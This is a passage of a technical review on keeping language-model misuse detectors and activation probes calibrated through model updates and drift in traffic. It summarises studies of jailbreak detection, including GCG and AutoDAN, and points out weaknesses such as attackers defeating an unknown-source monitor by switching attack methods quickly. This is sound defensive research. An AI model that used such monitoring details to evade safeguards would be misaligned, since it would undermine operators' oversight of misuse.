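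| Update | Median change in AUROC | Cases with a drop of 0.05 or more | Cases ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Other evidence also suggests that quantisation does little damage to the ranking. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced the separation of harmful content only slightly, from 5.67 to 5.42 standard deviations. An operator should still recheck the threshold after quantising, because neither study measured the FPR with the threshold frozen.

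Duan measured detection at a 1% FPR, setting a new threshold for each test. For the high-stakes monitor, the median loss in detection was 11.7 percentage points, even though the median AUROC fell by only 0.014. These figures are noisy because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% FPR allows only one false alarm.

Several differences could explain why Shire and Kim's rankings held up better. Duan's probes read only the last token, and Duan's statistics count all six layers equally, including layers an operator wouldn't choose. Shire and Kim averaged over tokens and reported their main results at the best layer. At other layers, their AUROC fell by as much as 0.106. The models, datasets and fine-tunes also differed, and Shire and Kim say they can't explain the gap.

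Both studies found that the information usually survives the update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In an extreme case, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* trained a model against a frozen probe, which moved activations across the probe's boundary, but a linear probe could still detect harmfulness. Results from simulated drift can be worse. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, small artificial perturbations reduced a safety classifier's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level. Neither study of real updates found such a collapse to be typical.

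Duan also trained a model to predict which monitors an update would damage, so that operators could test those first. In three of four tests, it ranked the damage better than simple averages from past updates did. This could help an operator with hundreds of monitors, but an operator with a single probe can simply score the stored prompts.

### Realigning the activations

Activation realignment keeps the old probe and converts the new model's activations before scoring them. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map $A$ that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one. The probe then scores $A(z'(x))$ instead of $z'(x)$.

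Duan tried this on 216 cases, and it succeeded in all 111 that needed repair. The criterion for success was lenient, requiring only that the monitor recover half of the lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. But the personal-information monitor, which had degraded most, recovered almost completely, with an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861 compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts failed, so the method needs the correspondence between the two models.

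Realignment can restore the ranking without making the old threshold accurate again. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map on 27 updates (their nine cells from each phase and nine LoRA fine-tunes). With ridge regression, the FPR at the old threshold was more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27. With a Procrustes map, which can rotate and shift the activations but not stretch them, the FPR was that far off in 13. Ridge regression tends to shrink its predictions towards the mean, which may be part of the problem. For example, if the map reduced the spread of benign scores by a fifth and left their mean unchanged, an FPR of 1% would fall to about 0.2%. Realignment is useful when the ranking has deteriorated, but the operator has to set a new threshold afterwards.

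### Calibrating the whole curve at each release

Some operators use several thresholds on one score, such as one for blocking and a lower one for logging. Cisco, in its own account of how it releases detectors, says that a customer who chose to block about one request in 1,000 should not silently get one in 200 or one in 20,000 after an update. This is the purpose of the common scale designed by Berlin, who works at the company. Each release gets a new map from raw scores to these values:

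| Calibrated score | Intended FPR |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |

To build the map, the operator scores $n$ benign examples with the new version and sorts them. The $k$-th highest score gets an estimated FPR of

$$\frac{k-0.3175}{n+0.365},$$

which is approximately the median of the true FPR at that rank. The map interpolates between these points and converts each estimated FPR to the fixed scale. A customer can keep blocking at 0.50 while the raw threshold behind that number changes with every release. Like a threshold set at the plain quantile, the scale is convenient but doesn't certify a budget.

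Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, with 59,706 legitimate transactions for calibration and 139,315 for testing. The realised FPRs were 1.02% for the 1% target, 0.1005% for 0.1% and 0.0093% for 0.01%. The last figure comes from 13 false alarms, and its 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. The experiment used a single version of one fraud detector, so it shows that the map works on new data from the same source but doesn't test it across successive releases or on activation probes. Cisco says the method doesn't replace fresh benign data, drift monitoring or detection tests.

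## Detecting score drift in live traffic

An operator can use stored prompts to measure how a model update changed the scores, but detecting a change in what users send requires monitoring live traffic, where almost no request has a label. The operator can still measure the alarm rate, the distribution of scores, and the activations. The activations contain the most information, but they also change in many ways that don't affect the operating point. Drift tests produce their own warnings, which this section calls "signals" to distinguish them from the detector's alarms.

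### A control chart for the alarm rate

A control chart plots a daily count against limits three standard deviations above and below its usual value. If $N$ independent benign requests arrive each day and the FPR is $f$, the number of false alarms has

$$\text{mean } Nf, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{Nf(1-f)} .$$

With 100,000 requests a day and a 1% FPR, the daily count of flagged requests has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 31, so limits three standard deviations from the mean are 906 and 1,094. If the FPR rises to 1.1%, the expected count is 1,100, just above the upper limit. Each day's count then has about a 57% chance of falling outside the limits, so detecting the change takes less than two days on average. Without drift, a count falls outside the limits on about 0.27% of days, or about once a year.

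True alarms barely affect this chart when misuse is rare. At a prevalence of one in 10,000 and a detection rate of 40%, they add four alarms a day.

The smallest relative change that reaches the limit is about $3/\sqrt{Nf}$, so a low false-positive budget makes drift harder to detect. With a 0.1% FPR, the same traffic produces 100 false alarms a day, and the rate has to rise by about 30% to reach the limit. The operator can also chart the number of requests above a lower cut-off, such as the score that 1% of requests normally exceed. That count is proportionally less noisy, but it helps only with changes that move scores at both cut-offs.

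The centre of the chart should come from several stable weeks of live traffic, not from the false-positive budget. If a threshold is set for a 1% false-positive rate on 10,000 prompts, the true rate has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so it could easily be 1.1% on the first day. A chart centred on 1% would then show drift although nothing had changed.

### Bursts and repeated users

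Real requests are not independent. If a customer's script resends one flagged prompt 300 times, it adds 300 alarms, which is more than nine standard deviations on the chart above. Less extreme repetition also widens the limits. With $b$ requests per user and a correlation $\rho$ between their false alarms, as in the earlier formula for effective sample size, the standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{Nf(1-f)\,\big[1+(b-1)\rho\big]} .$$

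With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation rises from 31 to 81, and the limits become 756 and 1,244. A rise to 1.1% then gives a signal on only about 5% of days, so detection takes about three weeks. If the operator kept the old limits, the chart would give a false signal roughly every four days.

Some variation affects all users at once. Suppose the FPR averages 1%, and changes in the mix of requests move it from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. At 100,000 independent requests a day, the daily count of false positives has a standard deviation of 59, or 5.9% of the mean. Ten times as much traffic reduces that only to 5.1%. Without the daily variation, the same increase in traffic would reduce it from 3.1% to 1.0%. A large service therefore can't rely on its volume to make small drifts visible.

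Estimating the standard deviation from past daily alarm counts is safer than using the binomial formula. Comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays removes a weekly cycle, and counting accounts with at least one alarm, instead of total alarms, limits the effect of a single script that triggers many.

### Testing the distribution of scores

The alarm rate depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls on. A test on the whole score distribution uses every score, but it may give little weight to the high scores that determine the false positive rate.

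The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, divides the scores into bins. If $p_b$ is the share of reference scores in bin $b$ and $q_b$ the share of new ones,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b-p_b)\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b} .$$

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means the distribution is stable, and one above 0.25 means it has changed a lot. These limits are unsuitable for a misuse detector. With ten equally full bins, the shift of 0.27 standard deviations that doubled a 1% FPR in the earlier example gives a PSI of only about 0.07. The PSI also can't detect movement within a bin. If the top bin holds a tenth of the scores, the FPR could rise from 1% to 5% without changing the PSI.

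The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance avoids bins. It is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_s \big|F_{\text{new}}(s)-F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big| .$$

With 10,000 reference scores and 100,000 new ones, a test at the 5% level flags drift when $D$ exceeds about 0.014. Suppose a new application supplies 1% of traffic, all of it benign and above the threshold. The FPR rises from 1% to 1.99%, but $D$ can't exceed 0.01, so the test will probably miss the change. A control chart of alarm counts would catch it, because the count rises from 1,000 to 1,990.

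These measures are still useful alongside the count. A new group of low-scoring requests or a change in the middle of the distribution may explain a change in the alarm rate, or be an early sign of a shift that later reaches the threshold. But a significant Kolmogorov-Smirnov result is weak evidence of a problem, since Shire and Kim found that the same test had low specificity after model updates.

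### Comparing activations

Two groups of requests can have the same scores but different activations. A two-sample test on activations checks whether a new batch could have come from the same distribution as a reference batch.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a kernel $k(x,y)$, a measure of similarity that is near 1 for close vectors and near 0 for distant ones. For batches $X$ and $Y$,

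$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)} ,$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs of different requests. If the batches come from the same distribution, requests are on average as similar across batches as within them, and the result is close to zero.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applies MMD to windows of 1,500 queries to detect attackers who try to copy a model by querying it many times. The method uses embeddings from a separate text encoder instead of the monitored model's activations, so it is only an analogy for misuse detection. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of MMD values from repeated comparisons of two benign batches. Each new window's score is its average MMD against 20 benign reference batches.

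| Share of the window from attackers | Windows detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Only 0.3% of benign windows gave a signal, well below the 5% expected from the percentile. This is probably because an average over 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. The benign test windows also came from the same dataset as the reference batches, so the 0.3% doesn't include false signals from ordinary changes in what users ask.

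The dilution results would be discouraging for misuse detection on pooled traffic even if they carried over exactly. A 5% share of a 1,500-request window is 75 requests, but at a prevalence of one in 10,000, the window would contain only 0.15 harmful requests on average. Testing one account or a group of linked accounts at a time makes more sense, because an attacker's requests can then make up a large share of the batch.

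The other common method trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell new activations from reference ones. If its accuracy on held-out requests is clearly above 50%, the distributions differ. Rare attacks raise this accuracy only slightly. When the two samples are equally large and attacks make up a share $r$ of otherwise unchanged traffic, even the best possible discriminator can't exceed $50\% + r/2$. For a 1% share the limit is 50.5%, and it takes about 90,000 held-out requests for that to be three standard errors above chance.

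Benign changes in traffic are often much easier to detect than attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that an early-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.866 for separating two harmless collections of prompts, but only 0.643 for separating harmful from benign prompts. An activation test at that layer could give a strong signal when users have only changed the subject. If the resulting shift in activations is perpendicular to a linear probe's weight vector, the probe's scores don't change.

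### Finding attacks diluted by benign traffic

In *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) describe a test for small groups of unusual examples. They note that trained classifiers lose power when anomalies are rare. Their test instead uses a few Gaussian kernels, each responding only to a small region of the data. Training moves the kernels towards regions where the new batch has more or fewer examples than the reference, and the kernels compete so that they don't all settle on the same region.

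The kernels together estimate $f(x)$, the logarithm of the ratio of the new density to the reference density. The test statistic measures how much better this estimate fits the new batch than the reference distribution does. A flexible model will always find some accidental differences, so Grosso and colleagues repeat the whole training procedure on batches without anomalies and set the signal threshold from the results. Accidental differences then make real anomalies harder to detect but don't raise the rate of false signals, as long as the reference batches still represent normal traffic.

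*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) proposes a test that compares batches of a language model's hidden states (its activations) with an attack-free reference. The argument for it is that jailbreaks refined over many attempts can evade even strong detectors that check one prompt at a time, so a defence should also examine batches. The test needs no labelled attacks and is designed to allow for batches in which most traffic is benign. On a collection of Llama 3 jailbreaks, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. This result doesn't establish that it works on a real service, where attacks could be far rarer than in a benchmark.

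The test also shows where in activation space the difference lies, which gives a reviewer a starting point. In this case the jailbreaks formed two nearly perpendicular groups, one of direct requests and one of requests wrapped in other text. Benign data split the same way, so finding one of these groups in a batch isn't enough evidence of an attack.

### The cost of testing every day

A daily test at the 5% level gives a false signal on one stable day in 20, or about 18 times a year. The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 79%. Running separate tests on the alarm rate, scores and activations can triple the number of false signals. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that repeating any fixed-sample test will eventually produce a false signal.

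Two quantities are therefore more useful than a daily error rate. The average run length is the expected time to a false signal without drift, and the detection delay is the expected time from a change to the signal. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, reduces the delay for small changes by adding up evidence over several days. If $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which day $t$'s count exceeds its usual value, the chart for increases computes

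$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

and gives a signal when $S_t$ exceeds $h$. A second sum uses $-z_t$ to detect decreases. With the common choices $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, the average times to a signal are:

| Change in the daily mean, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 days | 465 days |
| 0.5 | 155 days | 38 days |
| 1 | 44 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 6.3 days | 4.0 days |
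| 3 | 2.0 days | 2.6 days |

In the example with repeated users, a move from 1% to 1.1% is about 1.2 standard deviations. CUSUM would detect it in about a week, compared with three weeks for the control chart. Both sets of run lengths assume that daily counts are independent and roughly normal. Deviations caused by a busy week or a poorly estimated baseline can accumulate in the sum and cause a false signal.

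Anytime-valid tests give a guarantee that holds however often the operator checks. Most of them work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Let $a_t$ be 1 if request $t$ raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. To test whether the alarm rate is still at most 1%, start with a wealth of $W_0=1$ and update it after every request:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\big[1+\lambda(a_t-0.01)\big] .$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, an alarm multiplies the wealth by 1.099, and a request without an alarm multiplies it by 0.999. If each request has at most a 1% chance of raising an alarm, regardless of what happened on earlier requests, the expected wealth never grows. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, even if monitoring never stops. If the alarm rate is 1.1%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 61,000 requests.

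The bursts described earlier violate the condition "whatever happened before". A script that resends a flagged prompt 32 times in a row multiplies the wealth by about 20, which is enough to trigger a signal on its own. Treating each account as one unit would reduce this problem.

A single series of bets is also slow to detect a change that comes late. While the rate stays at 1%, the wealth typically falls by about 99% each day, so after ten stable days, a rise to 1.1% would take roughly another ten days to detect. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes the remedy, an e-detector, which starts a new bet at each time point. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that, in a similar scheme of repeated starts, if each test has a false-signal probability of at most $\delta$, the average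 time to a false signal is at least $1/\delta$. With one new bet a day and a signal at a wealth of 365, that average is at least a year. Detecting a rise to 1.1% would then take a little over a day if requests are independent.

The same method works for the scores themselves. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) monitors a number that a classifier computes for each input without needing a label. It converts each new value to its position in the original distribution, between 0 and 1. These positions are uniformly distributed if nothing has changed, so the test bets against uniformity. A probe's score could replace that number.

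As with conformal p-values, comparing every score with the same stored sample makes the scores' positions in that sample correlated. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) corrects for this by modelling the dependence exactly. A simpler test that ignores the dependence can eventually detect sampling error in the stored sample and report it as drift.

### Attacks from no known source

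The tests so far compare new traffic with normal traffic. Qian and colleagues ask, more narrowly, whether a stream of attack prompts could have come from any attack method the operator already knows. An attack source in their study is one attack method applied to one underlying model. A switch between two known sources should not produce a signal, because the operator has already calibrated for both.

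Their detector, Persist-3, reduces each prompt's activations to at most 32 dimensions and measures how far the prompt lies from each known source, relative to that source's spread. It turns each distance into a conformal p-value $p_k$ for source $k$, and then:

1. It averages $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts, separately for each source.
2. It takes the minimum of these averages.
3. It gives a signal if the minimum stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

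The minimum across sources is necessary because a stream from one known source looks unusual when compared with any of the others. The threshold in the main comparison was 2.556, so a stream reached it only if the geometric mean of its p-values was about 0.078 or lower for every source.

Requiring three prompts in a row to cross the threshold removes many chance crossings, which allows a lower threshold. In a test on shorter streams, Qian and colleagues recalibrated the threshold for each rule, and detection rose from 20.7% with one crossing to 46.7% with three in a row.

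The main comparison used four language models and 11 attack methods, withholding one method at a time. Each stream of 1,000 prompts switched to the withheld method halfway through. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of streams (confidence interval 33.5% to 62.7%). SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream with a new bet at each prompt, as in an e-detector, detected it in 64.8% (49.0% to 79.3%). The intervals are wide and overlap, mainly because there were only 11 attack methods to withhold. Neither Persist-3 nor SR-DKW gave a false signal on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source.

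The rival's advantage depends on calibrating it for the right stream length. In a follow-up with fixed thresholds, its false-signal rate was 0% on streams of 40 prompts, 3.5% on streams of 200 and 14.8% on streams of 1,000. Persist-3, which uses only the last 12 prompts, had rates of 0.05%, 0.3% and 1.0%. CUSUM did worse. It met the limits on short validation streams but gave a signal on 99.1% of test streams that only switched between known sources. When the validation streams were as long as the test streams, it detected no new sources.

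Detection was also poor for new methods that resembled a known one. A method's detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with its distance from the nearest known source. An attacker can exploit this by mixing methods. When streams alternated between a known and a new source every three prompts, Persist-3 signaled during only 8% of the new-source segments, compared with 45% when the segments were 12 prompts long. It still caught at least one new-source segment in 61% of the fast-switching streams.

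Qian and colleagues then added each monitor to two existing detectors, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, on stored Llama-2 data. After a signal, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream.

| System | Successful attacks blocked | Additional prompts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| MTK alone | 39.7% | none |
| MTK with Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% |
| MTK with SR-DKW | 49.7% | 10.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | none |
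| Prompt Guard 2 with Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 with SR-DKW | 40.0% | 16.1% |

For every 100 additional escalations, the monitors stopped five to eight attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Some gain was inevitable, because a monitor that can only add escalations never reduces the number of attacks blocked. Qian and colleagues didn't compare the monitors with another trigger that escalates equally often, so their results don't show whether the gain came from recognising new sources or just from escalating more often. The figures also hold only if escalation always prevents the harmful response.

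A larger obstacle to deployment is that every stream consisted entirely of attack prompts. The additional escalations therefore aren't false alarms on benign users, which the study doesn't measure. An operator also can't create a suitable stream by collecting the detector's alarms, because almost all of them come from benign requests when misuse is rare. Those requests probably resemble none of the known attack sources, so the monitor could report a new source almost permanently. A new attack that scores below the detector's threshold would never enter the stream. The method is better suited to accounts that other evidence has already linked to attacks.

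### More attacks or more false alarms

A signal that the alarm rate has risen doesn't identify the cause. If $\pi$ is the prevalence of misuse, $f$ the FPR and $d$ the detection rate,

$$\text{alarm rate} = (1-\pi)f+\pi d .$$

Live traffic reveals the left-hand side of the equation but none of the three quantities on the right. Suppose the number of flagged requests rises from 1,000 to 1,100 a day, out of 100,000 requests. The FPR may have risen from 1% to 1.1%, or attackers may have sent 250 more harmful requests, of which the detector caught 40%. Raising the threshold makes sense in the first case but would let more attacks through in the second.

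A steady alarm rate doesn't prove that scores are stable either. A fall in benign scores can offset the extra alarms from a rise in attacks, and 250 requests from a new attack family add no alarms if they all score below the threshold. Those requests would make up only 0.25% of the day's traffic, and Liu and colleagues' test missed 41% of windows even at a 5% share.

The score distribution and the activations can help narrow down the cause of extra alarms, for example by tracing them to one language or a few accounts. They can't establish the cause, because a new group of high-scoring requests could come from a jailbreak campaign or a class of toxicology students. If the operator has just updated the model, rerunning stored prompts shows how much of the change in scores the update caused. Otherwise, the operator has to label a sample of the new traffic to tell whether attacks or false alarms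 have increased.

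## Recalibrating from unlabelled traffic

Labels are slow and expensive to collect, while live traffic supplies millions of scores at no extra cost. Resetting a threshold from those scores alone, however, requires an assumption about how common misuse is or what scores harmful requests receive, and that assumption tends to fail during a wave of new attacks. A few hundred well-chosen labels can remove much of the need for it.

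### What traffic scores can't identify

If $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the densities of benign and harmful scores and $\pi$ is the prevalence of misuse, the scores in traffic have density

$$f_{\text{traffic}}(s) = (1-\pi)\,f_0(s) + \pi f_1(s).$$

The operator observes only the left-hand side, which is ambiguous in the same way as the alarm rate alone. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, the FPR is 1% and the detection rate is 40%, so the alarm rate is 1.39%. The operator would see the same scores if nobody misused the service but a group of benign users scored like attackers, making the FPR 1.39%. More traffic wouldn't help distinguish the two cases. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 submission that proves a related result for probes that predict a model's errors, namely that no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every model update.

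An upper limit on prevalence narrows the possibilities. If a share $r$ of traffic scores above the threshold and at most a share $\pi$ is harmful, then

$$\frac{r-\pi}{1-\pi} \;\le\; \text{FPR} \;\le\; \frac{r}{1-\pi}.$$

If prevalence is at most 0.01%, an alarm rate of 1% means the FPR is between 0.99% and 1.0001%, so the alarm rate closely approximates the FPR. If the alarm rate is 0.01%, the FPR could be anywhere from zero to 0.01%.

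This is why flagging the top 1% of traffic doesn't give a 1% FPR when misuse is common. Harmful requests take up some of the 1%, which leaves less for benign ones. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores with means 0 and 2, the top-1% cut gives:

| Prevalence | Threshold | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.33 | 1.00% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 2.34 | 0.96% | 37% |
| 1% | 2.46 | 0.69% | 32% |
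| 5% | 2.95 | 0.16% | 17% |

A threshold set to flag a fixed share of traffic rarely exceeds the false-alarm budget. But the threshold rises when attacks become more common, so the detector catches a smaller share of them. Flagging a fixed share is still sensible if the constraint is how many alarms reviewers can read.

### Two ways to estimate prevalence

Label-shift methods assume that $f_0$ and $f_1$ stay the same and only the prevalence $\pi$ changes. Such a change does not move the operating point, but correcting the map from scores to probabilities requires the new prevalence.

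Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate it from the detector's confusion matrix. With two classes, the method has three steps:

1. Measure the FPR $f$ and the detection rate $d$ on labelled data.
2. Measure the alarm rate $r$ on unlabelled traffic.
3. Solve $r = (1-\pi)f + \pi d$ for the prevalence:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{r-f}{d-f}.$$

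The detector's scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities, but the labelled data must include both classes, and the detection rate must differ from the FPR. The closer the two rates are, the more the division magnifies any error in $r$ or $f$.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities themselves. Let $p(x)$ be the calibrated probability that request $x$ is harmful at the prevalence $\pi_0$ of the training data. The procedure is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the unknown labels and the quantity that depends on them:

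1. Start with $\hat\pi = \pi_0$.
2. Correct every request's probability from prevalence $\pi_0$ to $\hat\pi$, using the shift in log-odds described earlier.
3. Set $\hat\pi$ to the average of the corrected probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\hat\pi$ stops changing.

If the detector with a 1% FPR and 40% detection flags 1,390 of 100,000 requests, the confusion-matrix method estimates that $(1.39-1)/(40-1) = 1\%$ of requests are harmful. If the training data were half harmful and the operator records only whether each request raised an alarm, EM starts with an estimate of 50%. At that prevalence, the probability of harm is 97.6% for a request that raised an alarm and 37.7% for any other request. The estimate falls to 38.6%, 28.5% and 20.5% in the first three rounds and eventually settles at 1%. The corrected probability that an alarm is real is then 29%. EM can also use the full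 score instead of just the alarm, which makes the estimate more precise if the probabilities are accurate.

Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion matrix method on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the confusion matrix. Correcting the network's outputs with the EM estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. But an error of several percentage points would make the estimate useless if misuse were only 0.1% of traffic.

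Even a perfect method would need a very accurate estimate of the FPR. An FPR measured on 10,000 benign prompts has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, and dividing by $d-f = 0.39$ gives an error of 0.26 percentage points in estimated prevalence. An operator could therefore notice prevalence rising to 1%, but couldn't distinguish one harmful request in 10,000 from one in 1,000.

### What happens when a new attack family arrives

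A new attack family changes $f_1$, which both methods assume is fixed. Suppose prevalence rises from 1% to 3%, and the additional requests come from a new family that the detector catches only 2% of the time. The alarm rate becomes

$$0.97 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 40\% + 0.02 \times 2\% = 1.41\% .$$

The confusion-matrix method now estimates a prevalence of 1.05%, and EM on the same alarms converges to the same value. Misuse has tripled, but the estimate has barely changed. The corrected map gives requests below the threshold a 0.6% probability of being harmful, but 2.6% of them are harmful.

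Using full scores doesn't solve this, because EM models the traffic as a mixture of the old benign and old harmful score distributions. New attacks that score like benign requests therefore count as benign. If a new group of benign users scores highly, the methods falsely indicate an increase in misuse.

Saerens and colleagues also offer a likelihood-ratio test for whether the prevalence has changed. In their simulations, it was significant in every run where the prevalence differed from the training data and in none where it was the same. But those simulations kept the distribution within each class fixed, and in real traffic a change in either class's distribution could also make the test significant.

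### Carrying a threshold's rank through a model update

In quantile transfer, the operator records what share of traffic scores above the old threshold, then sets the new threshold so that the same share scores above it after the update. This doesn't require estimating the prevalence. Shire and Kim tested the method with 1,000 prompts, of which 1% were harmful. When prevalence was the same before and after the update, the FPR was 0.98 to 1.09 times its 1% target.

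They then raised the prevalence after the update to 5% or 25%. On the Aegis 2.0 prompts, detection before the update was between 37% and 42%, so the old threshold flagged about

$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 40\% \approx 1.4\%$$

of traffic. The new threshold also has to flag 1.4%. If 5% of traffic is harmful, even a detector that gives every alarm to a harmful request can catch only $1.4/5 = 28\%$ of them. On WildGuardMix, where detection before the update was about 70%, the old threshold flagged 1.7% and the limits are slightly higher.

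| Dataset | Prevalence after update | Highest possible detection | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 5% | 28% | 20.5% to 22.9% |
| WildGuardMix | 5% | 34% | 31.2% and 32.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 25% | 5.6% | 3.7% to 5.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 25% | 6.8% | 6.1% and 6.6% |

The measured rates are slightly below the limits because benign requests still trigger some alarms. At 5% prevalence, the FPR was 0.12 to 0.31 times its target, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would think the update had gone well.

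The error is much milder in the other direction. If misuse disappeared after the update, the Aegis detector would flag 1.4% of benign requests instead of 1%.

Running the same saved requests through both models removes the problem, because the prevalence is then identical. This requires the operator to keep users' requests, not just their old scores. If the saved requests are known to be benign, the operator can reset the threshold on them directly, as described earlier.

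### Re-estimating the probe's rescaling constants

Restandardisation changes the probe's inputs instead of its threshold. The operator uses the new model's activations to recompute the means that the probe subtracts and the standard deviations it divides by, but keeps the probe's weights and threshold.

Shire and Kim found that recalibrating from unlabelled traffic works only if the new sample has the same mix of harmful and benign prompts as the training data. On the probe's training prompts, half of them harmful, the false positive rate was between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. On traffic with 1% harmful prompts, it was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on Aegis 2.0 and 22 to 24 times on WildGuardMix. In eight of the nine tests, recalibrating was worse than not recalibrating.

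The overshoot would occur even if the model hadn't changed. The original mean lies halfway between the averages of the two classes, while the mean of traffic lies almost exactly at the benign average. Subtracting the traffic mean therefore raises every score by

$$(0.50-0.01)\times(\text{mean harmful score}-\text{mean benign score}).$$

In the normal example, the two means are 2 apart, so scores rise by 0.98 and the FPR goes from 1% to 8.9%. The AUROC is 0.92, about the same as for the Aegis probes. An AUROC of 0.97, as on WildGuardMix, corresponds to means 2.66 apart and an FPR of about 15%, which accounts for much of the larger overshoot there. The calculation leaves out the new standard deviations, which also affect the scores.

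An operator who wants to restandardise should therefore use the stored training prompts, not live traffic.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Self-training updates the detector itself. The current detector labels the latest traffic, and the operator retrains it on those labels as if they were correct. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign WildChat queries, all dated from February to December 2023. To simulate how attacks spread, the researchers drew most of the jailbreaks from a public website in daily samples weighted by users' votes.

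Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to classify prompts, using human labels for the first month only. Without retraining, the detection rate over the whole period was 95.8% at a 0.1% false positive rate. With weekly retraining on the detector's own labels, it was 99.7%, the same as when all the labels came from humans. They attribute this to slow drift, since new jailbreaks resembled old ones closely enough for the previous week's detector to label them correctly.

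Less favourable conditions removed the benefit. These are detection rates at a 1% FPR with weekly retraining:

| Detector and initial labels | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights trained, one month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama, all weights trained, one week | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, all weights trained, one month | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
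| Classifier on a frozen Llama, one month | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The last row is the closest to an activation probe, because only a small classifier on top of the frozen model changes. Retraining on its own labels made it slightly worse, while retraining on human labels nearly eliminated its misses. Only the experiment in the first row was repeated, so the loss of 0.8 points could be noise. With one week of initial labels, retraining less often also lowered detection, to 96.7% with monthly retraining and 96.3% with retraining every two months.

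The dataset's high prevalence of harmful requests, about 17%, is a more serious obstacle to using the result. At that prevalence and a 0.1% FPR, nearly every request labelled harmful is harmful. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, a million requests would produce about 100 correct harmful labels and 1,000 incorrect ones. Retraining on those labels would train the detector to classify its false positives as harmful.

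Self-training also can't learn from attacks that the detector labels benign. Piet and colleagues tested their detector on two automated attacks absent from the dataset: GCG, which appends an optimised string, and AutoDAN. Among prompts that produced harmful responses, it caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. They therefore built a separate monitor that starts from harmful responses. It replaces the harmful request inside the suspected jailbreak with ten others, and flags the prompt if the responses cover at least five kinds of harm. The monitor caught 79% of successful GCG prompts and 51% of successful AutoDAN prompts.

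Qian and colleagues later addressed the same weakness with a test for attacks from an unknown source. If such a test flags an attack, that would be a good reason to pause self-training until people have labelled some of the new prompts.

### Labelling a sample chosen by score

A small number of human labels can measure the FPR accurately if most of them go to high-scoring requests. If a share $r$ of traffic raises an alarm and a share $q$ of those alarms is benign, then

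$$\text{FPR} = \frac{rq}{1-\pi} \approx rq .$$

The operator can count $r$ without labels, so only $q$ requires a sample. With many alarms to choose from, estimating the FPR to within a fraction $h$ of its value at 95% confidence takes about

$$n \approx \frac{4(1-q)}{h^2 q}$$

labels. For a precision of ±10%, this gives:

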